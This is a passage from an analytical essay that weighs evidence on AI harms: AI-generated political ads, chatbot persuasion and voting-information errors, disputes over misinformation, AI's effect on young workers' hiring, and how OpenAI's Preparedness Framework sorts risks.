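The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, used disclaimers, news reports and checks by its own staff to find advertisements that sponsors had generated or enhanced with AI. In May it had found 33, on which sponsors had spent about $20 million. By early September it had found 164, with spending of just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October the total had reached 220 advertisements and at least $137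 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) puts spending on such advertisements in the whole 2024 cycle at $50,000.

Those are minimum figures, since AI can be hard to spot and no federal rule requires sponsors to disclose its use. In the September count, 69% of the advertisements carried no AI disclaimer. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of them, and Democratic ones 11%.

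Even so, AI advertisements made up a small share of election ad spending. *Midterm ad spending set to shatter records* (2026) forecasts $11.6 billion for all midterm advertising, of which $137 million is about 1.2%. The dollar figures also don't show how cheaply fakes can be made, because they are estimates of what sponsors spent on each advertisement, and most of that normally goes on showing it. A video that cost $500 to make and $2 million to broadcast would add about $2 million to the total. The count of advertisements includes those that AI merely enhanced, so it doesn't measure how many were deceptive.

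Some of them were clearly provocative. Xinhua describes one in which a Republican candidate for governor embraces Hillary Clinton cheek to cheek, and another in which the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughs at a card reading "Celebrate 9/11". A viewer might take either scene for real footage or for a nasty cartoon, and spending figures don't measure how viewers interpreted them.

The election results don't show whether AI advertisements swayed voters either. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas, but he might have won by more without the deepfakes. Similarly, AI might have narrowed the margin for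 a candidate who used it and still lost. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements, such as people on either side of a boundary between two television markets.

Laboratory studies can test belief more directly. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes influenced opinion as much as real media did, and people rated them at least as credible. This shows that deepfakes can work, but comparing them with real footage doesn't measure what AI adds, because no real footage exists of a candidate saying something they never said. A study of marginal risk would compare deepfakes with what a propagandist would have used without AI, such as an actor, a misleading edit or a written lie.

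Fakes can also do damage by giving people a reason to doubt things that are true. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts worry voters will stop trusting real material. Politicians can exploit that doubt by dismissing an embarrassing recording as AI-generated, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that this excuse doesn't depend on AI. Donald Trump questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" tape was authentic years before anyone could easily generate such a recording. They think whether the excuse works depends mostly on whether people already trust the politician. They are right that the tactic is older than AI, so AI would amplify any harm rather than create it. Advertising totals can't show whether AI makes the excuse work more often.

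### Chatbots that argue

Unlike an advertisement, which gives everyone the same message, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might build relationships with people and then mislead them, but set this aside as "entirely speculative". Researchers have since tested a simpler version, in which a chatbot openly argues about politics, and published the results in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025.

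In an experiment with about 2,300 people before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters towards her. According to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*, the effect was about four times that of a typical political advertisement. Tests in Canada and Poland found larger effects. A study in Britain, led by researchers at Oxford, used 19 language models in about 91,000 conversations with about 77,000 people and also found the models persuasive. The chatbots were most persuasive when their arguments sounded factual, even though those arguments were often inaccurate.

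These findings are the strongest evidence against the view that no tool can make political persuasion much easier. But four times a very small effect may still be small, and participants had agreed to be in the experiments, whereas in ordinary life a voter has to start the conversation. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that people ask chatbots for political facts much more often than for advice on how to vote.

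The number of votes a message changes depends heavily on how many people it reaches. In an invented example, an advertisement changes the vote of one viewer in 1,000 and a chatbot conversation changes four in 1,000. In a state with ten million voters, an advertisement that reaches 60% of them would change 6,000 votes. Chatbots that reach 8% would change 3,200, even if they all argued for the same candidate. If they reached 20%, they would change 8,000.

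Twenty per cent is plausible, since one voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, according to an American Association of Political Consultants Foundation survey reported by Xinhua. Twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a service that tracks what language models tell people about candidates and recommends ways to influence it. The Center for Campaign Innovation, on the right, studies which sources the models cite. A campaign that succeeded in influencing what the models say would not need to build its own persuasive chatbot.

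Another experiment casts doubt on the importance of conversation. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which AI persuaded people to moderate their political views, but customised messages and in-depth conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. This may be compatible with the results of the *Nature* paper, which compared chatbots with advertisements rather than with a plain argument. Perhaps a good argument beats a typical advertisement, and a chatbot's main strength is producing good arguments on demand. If so, a well-written leaflet might do nearly as well as a chatbot, and AI would add less than the comparison with advertising suggests.

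Democratic politics depends on people changing each other's minds, so persuasion is also not a harm in itself. A claim of harm has to be narrower, for example that voters support a candidate because a chatbot told them something false. For that claim, the findings about inaccurate arguments matter more than the average shift in opinion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks in its safety framework before the papers appeared.

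### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can mislead a voter without anyone intending it to. Kapoor and Narayanan counted such errors as non-deceptive for that reason, though they warned that not everything in the non-deceptive half of the database was harmless. Simon, Altay and Mercier left these errors out of their analysis because the models were changing so quickly. They expected that people with little online experience would sometimes be misled, but saw no clear way for such errors to spread widely enough to endanger society.

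By 2026 researchers could check AI answers to voters' questions. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who asked chatbots and Google's AI summaries when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Some models refused to answer. About 92% to 95% of the answers were accurate, but accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If ten million voters each asked one such question, an error rate of 5% to 8% would mean 500,000 to 800,000 wrong answers. The audit didn't follow real voters, so it can't show how many people would miss a deadline or go to the wrong place as a result.

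Chatbot errors about voting are the clearest example in the misinformation debate of a harm that AI creates. When a chatbot invents a registration deadline, it gives the voter a falsehood that no person wrote. If voters miss the real deadline as a result, and would otherwise have found it, that harm could not have happened without the chatbot. The broader problem of voters getting wrong information about voting has a baseline well above zero, since they also get it from friends, old web pages and party volunteers.

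AI could even reduce the broader problem while creating the narrower one. Suppose 1,000 voters look up a deadline. A search engine would lead 900 of them to the right answer, and a chatbot would give 940 the right answer. If the errors are independent, the chatbot misleads 54 people who would have found the right answer by searching (60 × 0.9) and corrects 94 who would have got it wrong (100 × 0.94). The number of misinformed voters falls from 100 to 60, but 54 people have a legitimate complaint. As with the two medical treatments discussed earlier, the average doesn't show who was made worse off.

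The objection to these errors disappears if the system works perfectly. Nobody thinks Spanish speakers should get worse answers, so a company can fix the problem without taking a side in a political argument. Until then, it can send people to their local election office.

The Brennan Center's tests of six chatbots found both a strength and a serious weakness. When researchers gave the chatbots false claims about elections, such as that someone had rigged the voting machines, every chatbot consistently declined to endorse them. The chatbots did make small mistakes in their explanations. For example, Claude correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that ballots are only counted when party observers are present. A chatbot that answers a conspiracy theory this way probably still leaves the person better informed than before.

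Chatbots did much worse at checking pictures and recordings. The researchers asked them whether AI-generated material was authentic, and most got it wrong, even when they had generated the images. A new California law requires companies to offer free tools for detecting such material. Ahmed reports that the chatbots still failed when the researchers repeated the test after the law took effect. These failures harm people who were careful enough to check. Before chatbots, those people might have asked a friend, looked for a news report, or not checked at all, so the size of the harm depends on what the chatbot replaced.

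### Who decides what is false

A wrong election date is false by anyone's standard, but most political arguments are less clear. Kapoor and Narayanan note that misinformation has no agreed definition. They restrict the term to outright falsehoods because many people apply it to the other side's whole account of events. Their definition leaves out a campaign that misleads voters with a true statistic and a frightening soundtrack. A broader definition would include it, but someone would then have to judge which interpretations of the facts are fair.

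The dispute meets both tests for a conflict of values. It would continue even if AI companies labeled every generated image perfectly and every voter knew that the governor candidate had never embraced Hillary Clinton. Some people would still call the advertisement a lie about his loyalties, and others would defend it as caricature, which politicians have always had to put up with. They would agree on the facts about the picture but disagree about what campaigns may do. The argument is also more than a century old. People once feared that retouched photographs would deceive the public. A 1912 bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, but the Senate did not pass it.

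By June 2026, more than 30 American states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. These laws most commonly require a label, but some states ban certain material outright. The choice reflects how much lawmakers trust voters to judge a fake for themselves, and how much they fear that officials will misuse a power to ban speech.

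In a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, people who knew that AI had written a message found it just as persuasive (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). This is a problem for legislators who expect labels to protect voters from being persuaded. It matters less to those who think voters have a right to know what they are looking at, whether or not it changes their minds. Labels on fake videos serve a different purpose from labels on written arguments, because they tell viewers that the event never happened.

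Who should decide what counts as misinformation is a harder question still. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the president and the administration themselves repeat falsehoods about American elections. He said the federal government had withdrawn much of its support for election security, and that many local officials would no longer accept its help if it were offered again. Supporters of the administration would reject that account, so having the federal government decide what is true would satisfy few people.

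If governments don't decide what counts as misinformation, AI companies do so by default. When six chatbots refuse to endorse a claim that voting machines were rigged, their developers have in effect made a ruling that reaches millions of people. Such a ruling is easy to defend when the evidence is overwhelming, but harder when honest experts disagree or when the companies have an interest in the outcome, as they do in elections where they fund campaigns against AI regulation.

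AI has made this old conflict more urgent, but treating it as a technical problem has drawbacks. Simon and Altay argue that the focus on AI distracts people from older threats to elections, such as keeping eligible citizens from voting and intimidating election officials. They also warn that alarm about AI may itself reduce people's trust in democracy, so exaggerated claims about misinformation could cause some of the harm people fear from misinformation.

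### Five verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes political fakes cheaper | True, but a lower cost alone does not show an amplified harm | Proof that voters now see more fakes in total, or that AI fakes fool people whom cheap fakes would not |
| AI fakes change how people vote | Not shown | A comparison of similar voters who did and did not see AI advertisements in 2026 |
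| Chatbots persuade voters with false arguments | Possible amplified harm, with clear effects in experiments but a small audience so far | A trial during a real campaign, or more findings that one written argument works just as well |
| Chatbots give wrong answers to voters who would otherwise have found the right ones | Created harm, number of victims unknown | Records showing that voters check the answers elsewhere before acting on them, or audits that find almost no errors |
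| People disagree about what misinformation is and who should decide | Exposed conflict | Opposing parties accepting the same definition and the same judge once they agree on the facts |

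## Job losses

People who say AI is taking jobs may mean that employers hire fewer people because of it, that the people they would have hired end up worse off, or that the owners of the technology keep too much of the gain. Economists can test the claim about hiring with payroll records. Whether someone who isn't hired is worse off a few years later depends on unemployment benefits, retraining and what other work exists, so the same software can do more damage in one country than in another. The complaint about the gains is mostly a dispute over values, and people made the same complaint about looms long before AI.

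A testable version of the hiring claim is "Between November 2022 and June 2026, American employers hired fewer 22-to-25-year-olds into jobs such as customer service and software development than they would have without AI." The best-known study of the question is about this group.

### Young workers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any time. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, then compares how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release.

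Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%, so the sample shows no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

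Darling (2026), discussing an earlier version of the study in *The Tinder-ization of the job market*, warned that a "relative" decline need not mean fewer jobs, since the comparison group may have grown faster. The newer figures partly resolve this concern, because employment in the exposed jobs fell in absolute terms. But growth elsewhere offset most of the loss, and total employment for the age group fell by only about 2%.

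The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Departures fell in the exposed occupations too. Young people's employment fell in occupations where, according to usage records, people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. This difference may help explain why hiring fell.

### Ruling out interest rates, overhiring and offshoring

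American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. Employers had also learned from remote work that some jobs could be done from anywhere, including countries with lower wages. Any of these changes could have reduced office hiring without AI.

Economists separate such causes by comparing occupations that differ in their exposure to AI but are alike in other ways. In simplified form, they fit this equation to several hundred occupations:

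change in employment = a + b × (high AI exposure) + c × (other characteristic)

Here b is the gap that remains between more and less exposed occupations after allowing for the other characteristic. If rising interest rates were the real cause, adding each occupation's sensitivity to them should shrink b towards zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report these gaps between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25:

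| Characteristic added | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how expensive credit affected software companies. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

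To test whether overhiring explained the gap, the researchers excluded technology firms and, separately, all computer occupations. The gap stayed much the same. They also measured how much of the decline merely reversed a boom. Early in the pandemic, employment of young people in exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to other occupations, and it has since fallen by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall had returned it to its earlier level by late 2022. Overhiring doesn't explain the other 17. Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, reaches a similar conclusion about nine large software companies. Judged by the earlier relationship between their revenue and staff numbers, they had overhired only slightly in 2022 and had corrected that by the end of 2023. Two years later, they employed about 185,000 fewer people than that relationship predicted. But revenue can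 also grow because a company raises prices or sells more computing power, so not all of those jobs went to AI.

Offshoring is harder to observe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used payroll records, looked at jobs that employers can't easily send abroad because they have to be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young workers also fared worse in the jobs in this group that were more exposed to AI, so offshoring can't be the whole explanation. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much more of the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result in their records and suspect that the difference comes from the data.

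Education is the most serious problem. Controlling for it halves the gap, and controlling for all three characteristics leaves a gap that is no longer statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about −19 to +3 points. Perhaps the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason. But an AI system trained on text may be best at what colleges teach, and if so, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. There isn't enough information in the records to tell which explanation is right. The researchers treat the two estimates, 18 points and 9, as the ends of a range and describe their findings as early indicators, not proof that AI was the cause.

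### Why Denmark and Yale found so little

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who used AI, which ADP's records don't contain. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to monthly government records up to December 2024. They then compared workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers in the same occupation who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. This design removes any advantage the users already had, such as their higher earnings before chatbots existed.

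The researchers found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out an average change in earnings of more than 2% in either direction. The result held for software developers, daily users, workers who saved more than an hour a day, and workplaces that adopted chatbots. Young people's jobs in exposed occupations had also declined in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting AI were not driving the decline. This is the best evidence against attributing the American figures to AI.

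Timing may explain part of the difference, since the Danish records stop in 2024 and the American gap has widened since, but that gap was already large by then. The design of the studies probably matters more. Suppose two agencies each employ ten junior copywriters. One adopts chatbots and now needs eight. The other doesn't, but some of its clients start writing their own copy with chatbots, so it also cuts back to eight. A comparison of the two agencies would find no effect, although AI has eliminated four jobs. Comparing whole occupations would capture all four losses, but it would also capture the effects of anything else that happened to copywriters.

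The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, takes the widest view. It measures how much the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release, using a figure that amounts to the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix:

D = ½ × Σ |share of workers now − share at the start|

If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8%, nurses rise from 10% to 12% and nothing else changes, D is 2%. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in earlier periods, but that the difference was small and began before AI was in wide use. It also found no relation between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the lab's tracking in June 2026 still found no such relation.

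This is good evidence against a general collapse in office work, but much weaker evidence about young people, because D doesn't change if employers replace 23-year-old clerks with 45-year-old ones. The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs in 2022, so a 21-point divergence among those exposed workers amounts to at most about 1.2% of all jobs (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.21). The Yale and ADP results can therefore both be right.

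ADP's sample also has too many large firms and office jobs to represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap might be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. The decline therefore looks real in the industries people usually have in mind when they worry about AI, but the 19% figure doesn't apply to young Americans as a whole.

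Other researchers have found similar effects on young people in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim harm to particular groups. That seems too cautious given the latest payroll data. The youngest workers in the jobs that people most often hand over to AI have lost ground for more than three years, which no rival explanation predicts well. AI has probably reduced hiring of these workers, though perhaps by much less than the headline number.

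### 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit that wants to help people who lose work to AI (ABC News, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, 2026). According to the report, if white-collar jobs had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, the United States would now have about 33.4 million of them instead of about 31.9 million. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, add that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll study, most of the missing workers were never hired.

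The shortfall is measured against a baseline that assumes white-collar jobs would have kept growing at their pre-2019 rate. If growth would have slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019 even without AI, there would be no shortfall. An ageing population or a slower economy could have slowed growth that much. The report's own researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

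They make one comparison that bears more directly on AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts hardly changed in the economy as a whole, but was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely. These industries also tend to employ many graduates, so this evidence has the same weakness as the payroll study. It supports the idea that AI accounts for some of the 1.5 million, but doesn't show how much.

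### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoffs get more attention than jobs that employers never advertise. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts by the reason employers give. AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors* reports that from January to September 2025, employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI, 208,227 to economic conditions and 293,753 to DOGE, the federal government's cost-cutting drive. A widely shared count for the year put the AI total at 55,000. Darling points out that American employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. At that rate, 55,000 cuts would be about 0.3% of the year's layoffs.

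If the two counts are comparable, more than two-thirds of the 55,000 cuts came in the last few months of the year. A total that can jump like that depends on a few large announcements and how executives choose to explain them. Executives have a reason to mention AI, since investors may prefer a company that is modernising to one that is losing customers or hired too many people. Critics call this "AI washing". Executives can also have reasons to avoid mentioning AI. According to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy. Those cuts could be counted as AI-related or not.

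When a company attributes layoffs to AI, it is claiming that they would not have happened without AI, and outsiders can check that claim. If AI took over the work, the company should still be doing that work with fewer people. If the company closed the product or moved the team to another country, AI was not the cause. The company may also have dismissed people to pay for data centres. Those layoffs would not have happened without AI, but no AI system was doing the workers' jobs, and a better system would not necessarily have led to more layoffs.

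Counting layoffs can't give AI's total effect on jobs. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) cites an estimate by The Economist that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023, compared with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it. The apparent net gain leaves out people whom employers would otherwise have hired and people who left because they feared for their jobs, such as a software engineer who joined the police because AI had made coding dull and office work no longer felt secure.

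### Who ends up worse off

A 23-year-old who doesn't get a job in customer service may find a better one in a hospital, or spend a year unemployed. The hiring figures don't distinguish these outcomes, and studies of pay disagree. In the ADP records, which exclude bonuses and shares, base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse of the payroll study, with no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations that use Claude heavily. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and not significant for top earners. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The slower growth may instead be a return to normal, because low-paid workers had unusually large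 raises during the labour shortage of 2021 and 2022.

Research on earlier shocks shows how job losses from AI could affect earnings. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms were in trouble. About five years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the loss faded over roughly ten years. Graduates shut out of work by AI might do better than that, because employers in other fields are still hiring. They might also do worse, because recessions end and AI's effect on hiring may not.

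Much of the difference comes from public institutions. Danish graduates who join an unemployment insurance fund soon after finishing their studies can draw benefits without ever having held a job. American unemployment insurance generally requires past earnings, so it gives the least cover to the people most affected by slower hiring. More hopefully, Danish chatbot users who changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical work, had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other Danish workers, although they were too few to move the average and may have been unusually ambitious.

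Governments can act before economists agree on the cause of job losses. Fain (2026) reports in *No-Regrets Bets* that Rachel Lipson has proposed policies that help early-career workers even if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be limited. This is sensible because someone who can't get a first job needs the same help whether the cause is AI or interest rates.

### When the system works perfectly

Better engineering reduces most of the harms in the earlier sections. The repaired hospital software selected sicker patients, and a chatbot that gets every election deadline right does not mislead voters about them. Job losses are unusual because an insurance claims system that works perfectly, and that nobody misuses, can replace more claims handlers than one that makes mistakes. The objection to job losses therefore still applies under the flawless-system test, and is even stronger.

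A better system doesn't always mean fewer jobs, though, because lower prices bring in customers. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by a, wages stay the same, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls to 1/a of its old level. If a 1% cut in price raises sales by about ε%, sales grow to a^ε times their old level. Each worker now produces a times as much, so the number of workers needed changes to:

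a^ε ÷ a = a^(ε − 1)

| Output per worker | Customers respond weakly (ε = 0.5) | Customers respond strongly (ε = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 25% | 11% fewer workers | 12% more workers |
| Doubles | 29% fewer workers | 41% more workers |

Cheaper claims handling doesn't lead to more car accidents, so ε is low there and a better system eliminates more jobs. Cheaper software might have so many new uses that the number of programming jobs grows. The calculation applies only if each unit of output still needs some human work. If the system can do the whole job alone, meeting extra demand takes more computers but no more people.

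When a company replaces workers with AI, the harm and the benefit come from the same event, because the company saves money by not paying their wages. Suppose an insurer replaces ten clerks who earn $50,000 each with software that costs $100,000 a year. It saves $400,000 a year. If the clerks find other jobs at $35,000, together they lose $150,000 a year. An engineer can't remove that loss and keep the saving, so the only way to make up the loss is to move money. The insurer could pay the clerks $150,000 a year and still be $250,000 better off.

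Economists who follow Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks call such a change efficient because the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. People who accept every figure in the example can still disagree about whether the winners should. Some think the insurer's owners deserve the saving because they took the risk. Others would give the clerks a share because their past work trained the software, or would tax the gain because public money paid for much of the research. Competition might also lower premiums enough that customers get most of the saving, which would please anyone who thinks an economy exists to serve consumers.

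People with nothing at stake have long disagreed about job losses too, so the dispute is more than a clash of interests between clerks and owners. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo, who had thought machinery benefited every class, added a chapter to his main work conceding that it could harm workers.

The disagreement is also about the value of work. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. His reason, quoted by Irwin and Brown, is that tight job markets "give workers options", such as competing offers and better conditions. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Someone who sees work as a burden would prefer the cash payments.

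Displacement is therefore a harm AI creates, in the narrow sense that this clerk would have kept this job without it. Job loss to machines in general is a harm AI amplifies, since machines put people out of work before AI. Displacement is also part of an old conflict over who owns the gains from a machine. The harm and the conflict are inseparable because how the gains are divided determines how much harm remains. If the insurer makes up the clerks' lost pay in full, they still lose the work itself, which some of them will mind and others won't.

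### Choosing what to build

Several economists reject the assumption, made in much of this argument, that AI arrives from outside and leaves society only to divide the proceeds. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) distinguish the displacement that follows when a machine takes over a task from two effects that can offset it. Higher productivity raises demand for other work, and new technology can create tasks that people do better than machines. They worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are just cheap enough to replace a worker but save so little that nobody else gains much. A typical example is the self-checkout till, which leaves customers to scan their own shopping. On this account, a very capable system may harm workers less than a mediocre one, because it makes society richer and so raises demand for other work.

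Erik Brynjolfsson, who also leads the payroll study, made a related argument in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, executives and governments give too much weight to building machines that imitate people. When a machine extends what workers can do, employers still need them, so the workers can bargain for a share of the gain. The trap is that when a machine replaces workers, they lose both their income and the power to demand a different arrangement. He also argues that imitation limits what an economy can achieve. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, Greeks would have had very cheap pots and tunics, but none of the later inventions that account for most of today's prosperity.

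Tax policy affects whether companies replace workers with machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but software and equipment at about 5%. If those rates are treated as simple mark-ups, a worker who costs $100 before tax costs an employer more than $125, while a machine that costs $115 before tax costs about $121. The employer would choose the machine even though it is less efficient.

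Some evidence suggests that job losses depend on whether AI replaces people's work or adds to it. In the payroll study, jobs declined for young people where AI use mostly automated tasks. In Denmark, AI also created new work, such as checking its output and fitting it into office routines. One user in five took on such tasks in workplaces that actively supported adoption, compared with about 8% in workplaces with no AI policy. Employers therefore seem to have some influence over whether chatbots add to people's work or only replace it.

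However, the same model can extend some workers and replace others, depending on who uses it, so the distinction is less clear than the argument requires. A tool that helps a senior lawyer draft contracts may remove the reason to hire a junior one. The payroll study is consistent with this worry, since using AI as a complement was associated with small job gains for workers over 40 and no clear gain for the youngest. A company that avoids automation may also lose business to one that doesn't. If a government slows automation to protect jobs, customers who would have paid less also have a complaint.

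Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson are right that the present direction of AI development is not inevitable, and this changes who has to justify it. The ten clerks would have kept their jobs in a world without AI, so the insurer's software caused the job losses. But developers could have built tools for clerks instead, so the decision about what to build was also a cause, and the clerks had no part in it. What an AI company could do differently is a question of choosing interventions, but who decides what to build is part of the conflict over who owns the gains.

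### Verdicts on jobs

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI has reduced total employment | Not shown | American payrolls grew even in exposed occupations, and Yale finds no link between exposure and unemployment |
| Employers hire fewer young people in exposed occupations because of AI | Probably a created harm, size uncertain | The gap has kept widening and is largest where AI automates tasks, but education may explain half of it and the Danish study found no effect from adoption |
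| AI caused the layoffs that companies attribute to it | True of some, unknown for most | The counts record what employers say, and few outsiders have checked whether AI does the work now |
| People who lose work to AI are left worse off | Plausible, and dependent on institutions | Earlier job losses cut earnings for years, but nobody has yet followed the people AI displaced for that long |
| The gains from AI are shared unfairly | Exposed conflict | People who agree on every figure still disagree about who deserves the saving, as they did in Ricardo's time |

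## How AI companies' safety frameworks sort risks

AI companies' best-known safety frameworks cover biological weapons but leave out biased lending and lost jobs. Companies choose which harms to include partly by how severe they would be and partly by whether AI lets people do something they could not do before. The second criterion is close to asking whether AI creates or amplifies a harm.

### OpenAI's five criteria

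OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually explicit rule. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI has tests, or can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
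- **Net new:** people could not bring about the outcome, as described, with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI decided that three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It tests major new models for these capabilities and requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

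Most of the harm claims in earlier sections would fail at least one criterion.

| Claim | Result under OpenAI's criteria |
|---|---|
| Chatbots help novices make a known biological weapon | Could meet all five |
| Employers hire fewer young people because of AI | Fails, because the loss builds up slowly and governments can compensate people |
| Hospital software gives Black patients too little help | Fails, because the maker could repair the fault and the known harm is far below the limit |
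| A chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline | Fails on severity, even though AI created the harm |
| Using a chatbot defeats the purpose of an essay | Fails, because no pathway leads to a severe harm |

Edlich and Slok estimate that job losses take away $28 billion a year in wages. Over ten years that would add up to $280 billion, which is large enough to qualify if lost wages count as economic damage. Job losses still fail the criteria, mainly because they are gradual and money can make up for much of the loss. The criteria therefore cover sudden or permanent disasters and can exclude other large harms that AI causes.

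Measurability differs from the other criteria because it depends on how well a risk can be tested rather than how dangerous it is. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons closely in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It moved them to a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. One reason for doing this is that a threshold nobody can test gives false reassurance. But it also means that a company can start tracking a risk less closely when the danger has not decreased.

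### What "net new" means

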